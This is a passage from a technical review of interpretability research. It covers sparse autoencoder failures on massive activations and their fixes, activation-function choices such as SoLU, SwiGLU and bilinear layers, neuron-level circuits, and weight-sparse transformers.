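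3. Normalise each token's vector to a standard length, so that every token counts about equally. This makes the reported score more honest but did not improve the SAEs consistently. Content error barely changed in GPT-2 and rose by almost half in Qwen.

4. Whiten the activations, which means rotating them onto their principal components and dividing each component by its standard deviation. PC1 then counts no more than any other direction. In Qwen this lowered the content error by 39% but raised the total error to 2.4 times its former value.

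5. Add a penalty $\beta\sum_i f_i$ on the features' strengths to the TopK objective. In the example above, one aligned feature needs a total strength of $a$, whereas two leaning features need $a/\cos\theta$, or twice as much at 60°. With $\beta = 0.3$, recurrence among GPT-2's top 50 rose from 6.4% to 94.9%, and content error stayed within 1%.

6. Bypass PC1. Remove it from the activations, train the SAE on the rest, and add the original PC1 value back to the output:

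$$\hat x = \mu + \mathrm{SAE}\big((I-vv^\top)(x-\mu)\big) + vv^\top(x-\mu)$$

7. For a dictionary that already exists, exclude the features with an alignment of 0.01 or more from the importance ranking. This drops between 0.7% and 3.9% of the features that fire and leaves the SAE itself unchanged.

Delisle and Tan compared most of the preprocessing options on the same test tokens. The table gives the content FVU and the model's loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations at every token.

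| Method | GPT-2 content FVU | GPT-2 loss | Qwen content FVU | Qwen loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.137 | 4.114 | 0.323 | 2.505 |
| Norm filter during training only | 76.9 | 5.320 | 253 | 2.866 |
| Normalised mean and length | 0.138 | 4.129 | 0.474 | 2.656 |
| Whitened | 0.134 | 4.136 | 0.196 | 2.465 |
| PC1 bypassed | 0.134 | 4.116 | 0.202 | 2.465 |

The bypass looks like the best default for a new SAE. It matches whitening on content error without raising the total error, and it has no coefficient to tune. The gain comes at least partly from freed capacity, since the standard SAE uses about 63 of its 64 active features on directions aligned with PC1 on GPT-2's massive-activation tokens. The bypass row in the table uses 63 sparse features plus the PC1 value, so an extra number per token doesn't explain the gain. In most models the gain is small, with content error falling by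 0.8% to 4.9% everywhere except Qwen, where it fell by 34%.

The magnitude penalty is less predictable. In a second GPT-2 experiment with slightly different training settings, the same $\beta$ of 0.3 left only 53 features alive and explained none of the content. The penalty's effect also differs somewhat from the theory, which predicts a few features closely aligned with PC1. Instead, the number of partly aligned features rose from 65 to about 1,300, and most of those now recurred.

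The penalty helps explain why the type of SAE matters. ReLU SAEs with the basic penalty on feature strengths had top-50 recurrence of at least 95% in all eight models tested. TopK, BatchTopK and one form of JumpReLU, which restrict which features fire but not how strongly, all showed the problem in the six models where PC1 accounted for at least 93% of the variance. However, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the ReLU SAEs explained less variance than TopK at a similar sparsity, 83% compared with 89%.

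The bypass leaves PC1 unexplained, and PC1 isn't always a simple constant. When Delisle and Tan replaced each token's PC1 value with the average for its position, the loss hardly changed in GPT-2 or Llama-3.1-8B. In Qwen it rose from 2.58 to 4.44, so Qwen's PC1 value depends on the text as well as the position. An analyst who traces a circuit through a bypassed SAE should therefore keep PC1 as a separate component.

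### Whether the repaired features are more useful

Reproducible features might still be useless, so Delisle and Tan used subject–verb agreement to test whether the new rankings select features that control behaviour. From the top 50 features in each ranking, they chose the five that best switched the model between "is" and "are". They then copied those features' strengths from a prompt with a plural subject into one with a singular subject, or the reverse. An edit succeeded if it changed the model's preferred verb and if copying from a prompt that differed only in an unrelated noun did not change it.

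| Model | Standard ranking | Aligned features excluded | PC1 bypassed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0% | 9.0% | 7.1% |
| Pythia-160M | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0% | 31.9% | 37.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0% | 4.2% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 64.8% | 64.8% | 64.1% |

In the first four models, the top 50 features from the standard ranking did no better than random features. Some success rates with the repairs were low because the edits were weak. Doubling the edit strength raised the exclusion method's success rate to 49% in GPT-2, 73% in Pythia-1.4B and 47% in Qwen, while the standard ranking stayed below 1%. On a second task, in which the edit had to change which of two people a sentence referred to, the repairs helped GPT-2 somewhat, but no other model exceeded 4% with any ranking.

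The bypass had little effect on sparse probing, which trains a classifier on a handful of SAE features. With 20 features, average accuracy across four text-classification tasks changed by less than one percentage point in every model. This makes sense because sparse probing selects features by how well they predict the label, not by how much damage ablating them causes. PC1 also contains little information that these tasks need. A probe on GPT-2's full activations scored 80.0% with or without PC1, and a probe on PC1 alone scored 38%.

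Whitening seems to help probing. Sarawatula and Klindt (2025), in *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, compared SAEs with and without it on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. Whitening raised the accuracy of single-feature probes by about 7%, from roughly 0.75 to 0.81, but lowered the variance explained by about 5%. On the same two models, Delisle and Tan's bypass slightly lowered single-feature probe accuracy. The layers and tasks differed, but the contrast suggests that whitening helps by equalising many directions and not just by shrinking PC1. Sarawatula and Klindt warn that whitening also gives equal weight to directions that contain only noise.

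Crosscoders have the same weakness as SAEs. Delisle and Tan trained them on pairs of activations from Pythia-1.4B, for example from layers 12 and 16, or from a checkpoint about halfway through training and the final one. Only 3% to 4% of the top 50 features recurred across runs, compared with 83% to 93% when they bypassed PC1 in both inputs. Normalising each input did not help. A researcher who uses a crosscoder to find what changed during a model's training could therefore pick out features that a second crosscoder run would not reproduce.

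### Dense features are not all artefacts

Some SAE features fire mostly at the few tokens with massive activations. SAEs also learn dense features, which fire at more than 10% of tokens, and some researchers have tried to suppress these as training noise. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found that many dense features reflect real structure in the residual stream. They removed the directions of the dense features from the activations of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on the result, which learned almost no dense features. If dense features were only a by-product of SAE training, new ones should have appeared.

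Dense features often come in opposite pairs. An SAE's feature strengths can't be negative, so a quantity that can be positive or negative needs one feature for $+v$ and another for $-v$. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) derives such pairs from the training objective and notes that the pairs disappear if the SAE allows negative strengths. In Gemma 2 2B, one pair reconstructs most of PC1. Delisle and Tan's SAEs for the same model also contain two features closely aligned with PC1, and both features recur in every run.

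Other dense features track a token's position in its sentence, the first letter of the next word or the model's confidence. When Sun, Stolfo and colleagues removed one pair linked to confidence, the entropy of the predictions fell, and freezing the final normalisation scale greatly reduced the effect. The confidence neurons in GPT-2 work through the same mechanism. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense features, so the rest may include artefacts. An analyst should exclude features based on their alignment with PC1 rather than how often they fire.

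### Released dictionaries

Most people who use SAEs download pretrained ones, and the published score may be a poor measure of how well an SAE reconstructs content. Delisle and Tan measured the ratio of content FVU to total FVU in several public collections. In Llama Scope, for Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio was 1.02 to 1.06, so the total FVU is accurate enough. In Gemma Scope, for Gemma 2, the ratio was about 1.05 in most layers but reached 1.56 in a middle layer of the 9B model. In Gemma Scope 2, for Gemma 3, the median ratio was 2.1, and one SAE had a total FVU of 0.12 but a content FVU of 0.27.

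Qwen-Scope, for the Qwen3 models, needs the most care. Its developers removed tokens with extreme norms before training but did not publish the cutoff. With those tokens included, the content FVU at layer 7 is 178, far worse than predicting the mean. With 0.8% of tokens excluded, the content FVU is 0.25 and the total FVU is 0.24. Cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median norm gave identical results at that layer, so the exact value matters little there. At layer 30, a cutoff of 20 times the median norm removed no tokens, and the gap remained.

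Published scores also depend on the space the developers measured them in. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 normalise each token first. For one of these SAEs, the ratio is 1.03 in the normalised space and 10.9 after converting back to the original activations. To compare two collections, a user should compute the content FVU of both in the same space and on the same tokens.

### Why Gemma 2 does not settle the question of norm placement

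The two Gemma 2 models were the least affected of the ten. They use sandwich norm, while the other eight use pre-norm. This difference is a plausible reason, because sandwich norm greatly reduced the largest activation in the matched models that Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained.

The comparison can't prove that norm placement is responsible, because Gemma 2 also differs from the other models in its training data, tokeniser and attention design. Pythia-70M is a pre-norm model, and its top 50 features recur as often as the rest. Its first principal component (PC1) explains 82% of the variance, not much more than in Gemma-2-2B. In Pythia-1.4B, the problem disappears in the last layer, although norm placement is the same in every layer. PC1's share of the variance therefore predicts the problem better than the architecture does, and norm placement would matter only as one of the factors affecting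 that share.

PC1's share in Gemma-2-2B also depends heavily on the start-of-text token. It drops from 77% to 9% without that token, whereas in Llama-3.1-8B it stays at 98%. Sandwich norm does not always prevent massive activations. Gemma 3 uses it too, yet Owen and colleagues found enormous activations there, and the SAEs in Gemma Scope 2 show a larger gap than those in the original Gemma Scope.

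A proper test would train SAEs on those matched models and compare both the content FVU and the recurrence of the top features.

### What registers change in a vision model

The vision model DINOv2 allows a better comparison, because researchers can add registers to it without retraining. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on its image patches. In the standard model, a few background patches have extremely long vectors, and PC1 accounts for 96% of the variance. When they added one register and redirected the 50 neurons most active on those patches to that register, PC1's share fell to 4%. It was also 4% in a version of DINOv2 trained with four registers from the start.

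| DINOv2 version | PC1's share of variance | Total FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 96.2% | 0.013 | 0.343 |
| Register added later, 2 neurons | 75.7% | 0.085 | 0.349 |
| Register added later, 50 neurons | 4.0% | 0.415 | 0.429 |
| Registers during training | 4.0% | 0.428 | 0.441 |

With registers, total FVU nearly equals the content error, so it reflects more accurately how well the SAE reconstructs content. This is the main reason total FVU rises more than 30-fold when registers are added. Content error also rose somewhat, but its values with and without registers aren't directly comparable, because the register also changes what the patches contain.

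Registers did not clearly make the features more reproducible. The share of all features that recur fell from 29% to 16% in the version trained with registers, although the typical best match between runs became closer. The SAEs also trained on only 512 images. Design teams can rely on the finding that giving massive activations a separate place removes the dominant direction from the other tokens, but the results don't yet show that SAEs find better features in those tokens.

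Researchers who want to study the unusual tokens, not just remove them, can also train separate dictionaries. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) splits DINOv2's layer 8 activations into three groups: registers, the 2.37% of patches with the longest vectors, and ordinary patches. It divides each group's activations by that group's scale and trains a separate SAE on each, so the long vectors can't dominate the error for the rest.

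## Choosing the activation function in MLP blocks

Researchers use SAEs to look for interpretable features in a trained model. Model designers can instead try to make the neurons themselves interpretable, or make the MLP weights simple enough to analyse directly. The activation function and any gating largely determine how far either is possible.

### Why neurons have special axes

Neurons form a privileged basis, unlike the channels of the residual stream, because the activation function acts on each one separately. Suppose two neurons have inputs of $(1, -1)$. ReLU turns them into $(1, 0)$. If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, they become $(1.41, 0)$. ReLU leaves that vector unchanged, and rotating it back gives $(1, -1)$ instead of $(1, 0)$.

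A feature that has a neuron to itself can switch off without affecting any other feature, so training may favour lining features up with neurons. The benefits of superposition can outweigh this advantage, so alignment isn't guaranteed.

### What each function offers an analyst

In the table, $z = w\cdot x$ is a neuron's input, $x$ is the normalised vector that enters the block, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution.

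| Function | Value of neuron $i$ | What an analyst can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | $\max(0, z_i)$ | See exactly which neurons are off, and treat the block as linear while that pattern holds |
| GELU | $z_i\,\Phi(z_i)$ | The same, but only approximately |
| SwiGLU | $\mathrm{SiLU}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}}\cdot x)$ | Compare two input directions per neuron, and interpret both signs of its value |
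| SoLU | $z_i\, e^{z_i}/\sum_k e^{z_k}$ | Explain more neurons from their strongest activations |
| Bilinear | $(w\cdot x)(v\cdot x)$ | Write the whole block as a set of matrices and decompose them without running any text |

ReLU is the easiest activation function to reason about. For a fixed set of active neurons, the block is one matrix, $W_{\text{out}} D\, W_{\text{in}}$, where $D$ is diagonal with ones for active neurons and zeros for the rest. In principle, an analyst could list every pattern of active neurons and study the linear map for each. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tried this on a two-layer bracket-matching transformer with about 104,000 parameters and 256 neurons per MLP block. Across 220,738 samples, the first block used 67,313 different patterns and the second used 145,834. The second block's list is exact, but it has about two patterns for every three samples,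 so it does little to summarise the block's behaviour.

GELU and SiLU are smooth functions that shrink small inputs that ReLU would set to zero (*Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference*, 2025). GELU turns −1 into −0.16, for instance, so an analyst has to choose a threshold below which a neuron counts as off. Teams can also get exact zeros after training a model with a smooth function. *Bug or Feature²* (2026) describes ReLUfication, which switches the trained model to a ReLU variant with brief fine-tuning.

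Lower capability is a good reason not to train with ReLU from the start. *Training nGPT* (2026) compared SwiGLU with squared ReLU in models of up to 30 billion parameters. SwiGLU had a lower training loss, and the gap grew with scale to reach 1%. Although SwiGLU ran up to 5% slower, the paper estimates its net advantage at 15 to 20%.

### Reading a SwiGLU neuron

A ReLU neuron has one input direction and can only add its output vector, whereas a SwiGLU neuron has two input directions and can add or subtract it. *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2025) gives the example of a neuron whose gate direction means "a verb is expected next" and whose linear direction means "review". The neuron's values for some illustrative scores are as follows.

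| Gate score | Linear score | SiLU of the gate score | Neuron's value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2.86 | 5.72 |
| 3 | −2 | 2.86 | −5.72 |
| −1 | 2 | −0.27 | −0.54 |
| −1 | −2 | −0.27 | 0.54 |

In the first two rows, the same neuron writes in opposite directions. Someone who collects only the texts with the highest activations would miss the second row and describe only half of what the neuron does. The last two rows come from the slightly negative part of SiLU, which many accounts ignore by treating the function as a soft ReLU. Gerstner and Schütze found neurons where that part clearly mattered. The activation's sign has no fixed meaning, because flipping the signs of both $w_{\text{in}}$ and $w_{\text{out}}$ leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged.

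Two input directions also give an analyst more to study. Gerstner and Schütze compared the weight vectors of neurons in 12 Llama, Gemma, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi models by cosine similarity, which requires no text. Neurons in early and middle layers tended to write the direction they read, reinforcing it, while those in later layers tended to write its opposite. Many neurons also had gate and linear directions that were nearly at right angles but seemed to represent the same concept, which an analysis of only one direction would miss.

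### SoLU, an activation function designed for interpretability

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, asked whether a different activation function could push features onto single neurons. The work came from Anthropic and is one of the few studies to change an architecture and then measure the interpretability of the result. GELU is close to $z\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(1.7z)$, and they replaced the sigmoid with a softmax across the neurons:

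$$\mathrm{SoLU}(z) = z \odot \mathrm{softmax}(z)$$

Large values now suppress small ones:

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(4,1,4,1)\approx(2,0,2,0)$$

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(4,0,0,0)\approx(4,0,0,0), \qquad \mathrm{SoLU}(1,1,1,1)=\left(\tfrac14,\tfrac14,\tfrac14,\tfrac14\right)$$

A feature on one neuron passes through almost unchanged, while a feature spread evenly over four neurons loses three quarters of its length. Shrinking features that are spread across neurons should discourage superposition.

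Using SoLU alone also reduced performance to that of an ordinary model 30 to 50% smaller, and the loss was greater in larger models. Adding a LayerNorm directly after SoLU removed this loss. Elhage and colleagues trained matched pairs of models with 1 to 64 layers, the largest with about 50 billion parameters. Every SoLU model with the extra LayerNorm performed like a baseline between 0.95 and 1.05 times its size, and the largest performed like one 1.01 times its size. Results on seven downstream tests were similar overall, with arithmetic somewhat better and trivia questions somewhat worse. Training slowed by less than 1%.

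To measure interpretability, some of the paper's authors rated neurons without knowing which model each came from. They spent one or two minutes per neuron looking at about 20 text snippets that strongly activated it. A neuron counted as interpretable if one rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. They rated 60 neurons from each model at each of five sizes, plus 60 from a control, 660 in all.

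In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. This gain is based on four model pairs and is far too large to be chance. In the 64-layer model, the share rose only from 33% to 42%. With 60 neurons assessed per model, that is about 20 neurons against 25, a difference that could easily be chance. Elhage and colleagues suggest that larger models may represent ideas too sophisticated for people to recognise in two minutes, but they also allow that the effect itself may weaken with depth.

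The control was a 16-layer model with the extra LayerNorm but no SoLU. It scored about halfway between the baseline and the SoLU model, so part of the improvement came from the extra LayerNorm.

The readable neurons were often specific. One in a one-layer model responded to base64, an encoding that looks like random letters, and raised the scores of similar strings. In larger models, three early neurons each responded to the word "die" in a different language (German, Dutch or Afrikaans). A middle-layer neuron responded to numbers only when they counted people. The researchers had previously made almost no progress on early MLP layers in ordinary models, so this was a practical advance even if the rating method was rough.

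### How the extra LayerNorm hides features

Rescaling a vector doesn't change what LayerNorm makes of it. The denominator of the softmax is one positive number shared by every neuron, so it cancels:

$$\mathrm{LN}\big(\mathrm{SoLU}(z)\big)=\mathrm{LN}\!\left(\frac{z\odot e^{z}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}\right)=\mathrm{LN}\big(z\odot e^{z}\big)$$

The LayerNorm after SoLU cancels the division in SoLU, so the division does not affect the rest of the model. It changes only the activations that an analyst sees before the LayerNorm, which are the ones the raters used.

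One input might have a feature on a single neuron, $(4,0,0,0)$, and another a feature on two neurons, $(1,1,0,0)$. SoLU turns these into vectors of length 3.79 and 0.52. LayerNorm then turns those into $(1.73,-0.58,-0.58,-0.58)$ and $(1,1,-1,-1)$, which both have length 2. An analyst looking at the SoLU values would see one strong feature and one faint one, but the next matrix receives them at equal strength.

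The suppression does survive within a single input. If the neurons' inputs are $(4,1,1,1)$, $z\odot e^z$ is about $(218, 2.7, 2.7, 2.7)$, so a ratio of 4 to 1 becomes 80 to 1, and LayerNorm can't undo that. Elhage and colleagues therefore suspect that there are two tiers of features. Features aligned with neurons dominate whenever they are present, and features spread across neurons are passed on at full strength when no aligned feature is active.

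"Softmax Linear Units" looked for hidden features by comparing texts at many activation levels, not just the strongest, before and after the LayerNorm. One neuron seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially in phrases about parts of the body. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples by whether they fitted that description. Among weak activations, the values after the LayerNorm were much more likely to come from unrelated text. The sorting was informal and not blinded, but the result matches the algebra. The features that became harder to see may be essential to the model's performance, and someone who reads only the SoLU values could wrongly believe they have found every feature.

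The rating method has a related weakness, which Elhage and colleagues acknowledged in a note added after publication. A neuron can respond to one thing when strongly active and to many things when weakly active. SoLU amplifies strong activations relative to weak ones, so it may improve a score based on the strongest examples without making the neuron monosemantic. Elhage and colleagues no longer consider that score a good guide for designing architectures, and point to Bricken and colleagues, who in 2023 used a sparse autoencoder and examined the full range of activations.

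A better score would also count weak activations. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (2026) uses one to compare ReLU, GELU, ReGLU (a gated layer with a ReLU gate) and SwiGLU on artificial data with 50 known clusters. The score is the share of a neuron's total activation energy that comes from the cluster it specialises in. The uniform baseline is 2%, and anything over 50% means that one cluster dominates. The average covers only neurons that pass a specialisation threshold, so interpreting it also requires the number that fail. The score is also hard to apply to language models because real text has no agreed list of clusters.

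### Bilinear layers and their eigenvectors

Bilinear layers take a different approach and make individual neurons less important. They are gated layers without the SiLU step:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x)=P\big((Wx)\odot(Vx)\big)$$

Each neuron multiplies two linear functions of the input. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, start by choosing an output direction $u$, such as the unembedding column for a token. Let $w_a$ and $v_a$ be the input weights of neuron $a$, and $p_a$ its output vector. The amount the block writes along $u$ is

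$$u\cdot\mathrm{MLP}(x)=\sum_a (u\cdot p_a)(w_a\cdot x)(v_a\cdot x)=x^\top Q\,x$$

$$Q=\sum_a (u\cdot p_a)\,\tfrac12\big(w_a v_a^\top+v_a w_a^\top\big)$$

Averaging $w_av_a^\top$ with its transpose changes nothing, because the same vector $x$ stands on both sides of the matrix. It does make $Q$ symmetric, so $Q$ has real eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ and orthogonal eigenvectors $e_i$, and

$$x^\top Q\,x=\sum_i \lambda_i\,(e_i\cdot x)^2$$

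This eigendecomposition exactly describes everything in the block that affects $u$, and it requires only the weights. If a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, a few input directions explain most of the result. Researchers used an approximate version to find the direction that triggers massive activations in SwiGLU models.

Suppose a block should respond when both "not" and a negative word like "bad" are present. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the strengths of those two features. Their product does the job, and its decomposition is

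$$x_1x_2=\tfrac12\left(\frac{x_1+x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)^2-\tfrac12\left(\frac{x_1-x_2}{\sqrt2}\right)^2$$

If only one feature is present, with strength 1, the two terms are $\frac14$ and $-\frac14$ and cancel. If both are present, the first term is 1 and the second is 0.

Pearce and colleagues found almost this circuit in a six-layer model with 33 million parameters, trained on simple stories. They used an SAE feature that promotes positive words after a negation. Its matrix had one large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative one, −0.66. Sentiment features alone activated the two eigenvectors about equally, and adding a negation feature favoured the one with the positive eigenvalue. When the SAE feature was active, these two eigenvectors alone predicted its strength with a correlation of 0.76. They say they picked this example for its clarity.

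They also ran a broader test on that model and on two others with 162 and 335 million parameters. For the average SAE feature, one eigenvector predicted how strongly the feature activated, on inputs where it was active, with a correlation of about 0.65. Two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 for most features. But the result depends heavily on how long the SAE is trained. Training the SAEs for 16 times as long raised the average correlation with two eigenvectors from 0.17 to 0.59, while the normalised reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15, so the method can appear to fail on an undertrained SAE whose reconstruction error is only slightly higher.

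This dependence also limits the claim that the method needs no data. In a shallow image classifier, the output directions are the classes, and Pearce and colleagues could recover a hidden labelling rule from the weights alone. In a deeper language model, the useful output directions come from SAEs, which must be trained on text. Eigenvectors of one matrix also have to be at right angles to each other, so they may mix the true features if those are not.

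Another advantage of bilinear layers in a pre-norm model is that the preceding normalisation layer's scaling changes only the size of the block's output, not its direction. Dividing the input by a scale $s$ divides the output by $s^2$. In a SwiGLU block, rescaling the input also changes the sigmoid factor in each gate, which can change the output's direction.

### What bilinear layers cost

Pearce and colleagues compared the loss of six-layer models with about 30 million parameters.

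| Training budget | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same amount of data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| Same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% less data, but each step took longer, so its advantage nearly disappeared when both models trained for the same amount of time. A faster implementation of SwiGLU could restore that advantage.

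Riggs (2026), in *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, repeated the comparison with models of about 500 million parameters on web text and found bilinear and SwiGLU layers practically equal. Also replacing the softmax in attention with products required about 4% more data to reach the same loss. Riggs estimates that the effect of the attention change is between 15% worse and 10% better, partly because that variant had 10% more parameters. Smaller versions of these variants did much worse, which Riggs attributes to training settings tuned for standard attention.

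A team can also convert an existing model. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026), a survey, says that a bilinear MLP requires training from scratch because deployed models use gated layers with a nonlinearity. Pearce and colleagues had already shown a way around this. SiLU is the case $\beta=1$ of

$$\mathrm{Swish}_\beta(z)=z\cdot\mathrm{sigmoid}(\beta z)$$

and at $\beta=0$ the sigmoid is always one half, so the function is linear. They lowered $\beta$ from 1 to 0 in TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, over 120 million tokens and then trained for another 280 million. The loss ended about 0.05 above that of a control with the same extra training, and the gap was still closing. That is a noticeable cost, but they tried only one schedule.

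No published bilinear language model appears to come close to the 50 billion parameters at which SoLU's advantage faded. Estimates of the performance penalty are encouraging up to about a billion parameters, but both the penalty and the benefit are unknown beyond that.

### Comparing two models by their weights

More recent work uses bilinear layers to test whether two models compute the same function. Comparing weights is unreliable because swapping two neurons changes the weight matrices but not the function, and comparing outputs on test data doesn't show whether the models agree on other inputs. Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, also replace softmax attention, so that the whole network is a polynomial whose coefficients form one large array. They then compute the cosine similarity between the two models' arrays, symmetrised in the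 same way as $Q$, using an efficient recursion that doesn't require building the full arrays. The similarity equals 1 only if the two functions are identical up to a positive factor.

They tested the measure on a backdoor. While training on photographs of house numbers, they stamped a small black diamond on 10% of the images and labelled those images as the digit 9. Comparing outputs on clean images did not reveal the backdoor, because those images lacked the diamond that triggers it. The weight-based measure detected the backdoor and traced it to the digit 9.

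The test needed a trusted earlier version of the model for comparison, which an outside auditor may not have. The measure also weights inputs as if they followed a normal distribution, so a large change on realistic text might look small, or a small one large. The largest language model tested had two layers. Still, no equivalent exists for SwiGLU or softmax models, and detecting a backdoor without knowing its trigger is a strong reason to keep working on the architectures that allow it.

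### Whether readable neurons still matter

SAEs and transcoders seemed to make the choice of activation function irrelevant to interpretability. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* argues that an interpretable feature usually involves very many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, so a circuit made of neurons is either enormous or specific to one input. A transcoder avoids this problem by replacing the MLP block with a wider one whose units are rarely active.

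In small gated models, a simple feature can be hard to see in any single neuron. *Sparsity Moves Computation* (2026) trained transformers on tasks such as modular addition, which networks often solve by representing numbers as waves of different frequencies. A score for how strongly a unit concentrates on one frequency averaged 0.17 for single neurons and 0.48 for the main direction of variation across neurons. Using GELU instead of SiLU in the gate gave nearly the same figures.

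The strongest evidence for neurons comes from the Transluce paper *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026). Arora, Wu and colleagues looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, a SwiGLU model, using a standard test of subject–verb agreement with sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like…". They ranked units by estimated importance, kept the top $k$, set the rest to their mean values and measured how much of the preference for the correct verb remained.

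Arora and colleagues argue that earlier comparisons underrated neurons because they used the MLP block's output as the baseline, and that vector belongs to the residual stream, which has no privileged basis. Using the neurons' activations before the output matrix gave circuits about 100 times smaller. SAE features still did slightly better until the researchers also changed the attribution method. With the new method, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, and removing them almost eliminated it. These neuron circuits were as sparse as the SAE circuits and avoided the reconstruction error that an SAE introduces.

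The attribution method RelP needs one backward pass. It freezes the normalisation scale, the attention pattern and the sigmoid inside SiLU. With the sigmoid frozen, a SwiGLU neuron is a constant times the product of two linear functions, so each MLP block becomes a bilinear layer for that input. Multiplying the gradient by the input then counts the product twice, so RelP halves the gradient. An analyst of a SwiGLU model has to repeat the freezing for each prompt, whereas a bilinear model has this simpler structure on every prompt.

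Arora and colleagues also repeated a case study that Anthropic had done with cross-layer transcoders. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. The method returned 257 neurons. The researchers selected 23 that had informative descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Changing a group's strength altered the model's top answer for five of the six groups, and suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron switched the answer from the capital to the state.

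The neurons in a small circuit aren't necessarily monosemantic. The 200 neurons for verb agreement may serve unrelated functions in other sentences, and mean ablation on one task wouldn't reveal this. The authors concede that a person still has to interpret hundreds of neurons per prompt, and their agreement test uses simple templates. They also suggest that the switch to gated MLPs may have let models store more features without losing sparsity. That is possible, but they didn't compare a gated model with an ungated one.

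Other studies find a mixture of readable and entangled neurons. Davies (2025), in *Flash Interpretability*, found "dog" and "California" neurons in Llama 3.1 8B. Fixing the dog neuron at a chosen value made the chat version always talk about dogs when asked for its favourite animal. *Darkness Visible* (2026) identifies 27 readable neurons in one GPT-2 layer that control how the layer processes a token, but reports that the neurons holding content remain entangled. Readable neurons may therefore be easiest to find among those least relevant to what a model knows.

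Even entangled neurons can be a useful starting point. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) split each neuron's weight vector into directions that strongly affect only a few vocabulary tokens, without running the model on any text. They sampled 100 neurons from each of two layers in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. Between 46% and 71% of their descriptions correctly predicted what would activate the neuron, compared with 33% to 49% for descriptions based on SAE features. However, the SAEs were trained to reconstruct the residual stream, not to decompose neuron weights.

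The activation function also matters to researchers who replace the MLP block altogether. *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) trained sparse replacement layers for Llama-3.2-3B. Reconstruction error was almost ten times smaller with a Swish-gated input stage like the model's own than with ReLU or GELU. A standard ReLU transcoder has no multiplicative gate, so it can only approximate the products that a SwiGLU model computes, which probably causes some of its error.

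For a large general-purpose model, the evidence doesn't justify giving up SwiGLU to get more readable neurons. SoLU's gain was smallest at the largest size, and circuit tracing already works on SwiGLU neurons. A team training such a model should let researchers record the neurons' signed values before the output matrix, along with both the gate and linear scores. Bilinear layers are a reasonable choice for models of up to about a billion parameters, where the measured penalty is small and researchers can use the weights to answer questions that no set of test prompts can answer.

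## Training models built to be inspected

Even a neuron with a clear meaning is hard to trace in an ordinary transformer, because it has a weight connecting it to every channel of the residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI removed almost all of these connections during training and measured how small the circuits became. A circuit is the set of components that performs one task.

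### Forcing most weights to zero

The models follow GPT-2's design and are trained on Python code. Most have eight layers and 2,048 channels. After each AdamW step, the training program keeps the largest entries of each weight matrix by magnitude and sets the rest to zero. It does the same for embeddings and biases. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

Which weights are nonzero can change during training, because the optimiser still computes an update for every weight. If the smallest weight kept in a matrix is 0.05, a zeroed weight that gets an update of 0.06 replaces it, and one that gets 0.04 is set back to zero. The models start out dense, and the number of nonzero weights allowed falls steadily over the first half of training, which considerably improves optimisation.

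Each channel that carries a concept needs weights to write it and weights to read it. Because the model has so few nonzero weights, training should favour giving a concept its own channel or neuron over spreading it across many. Widening the model without allowing more nonzero weights strengthens this effect, because each neuron then has fewer connections.

### Architecture choices made for analysis

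Several components differ from GPT-2's to make the model easier to interpret. Gao and colleagues replaced LayerNorm with RMSNorm so that a zero in the residual stream keeps its meaning. LayerNorm would turn $(2,0,0,0)$ into about $(1.73,-0.58,-0.58,-0.58)$, so the next block would receive nonzero values on three channels that were zero. RMSNorm leaves the vector unchanged. Its gains can also be folded into the neighbouring weights without creating new nonzero entries, because a gain times zero is zero. Folding LayerNorm's mean subtraction into a sparse matrix would make most of the zeros nonzero.

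Gao and colleagues used the GELU activation function, as in GPT-2, and the paper gives no interpretability reason for it. At many points in the attention and MLP blocks, they also added a step called AbsTopK, which keeps the largest quarter of the values by magnitude and sets the rest to zero. Some of this sparsity improved the trade-off between capability and circuit size, but too much made it worse.

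Some models have a learned sink term in the softmax denominator, like the one in gpt-oss. The sink term made attention circuits cleaner with little effect on the loss. The attention heads have only 16 dimensions, which seemed to make them less polysemantic but makes them run less efficiently on hardware.

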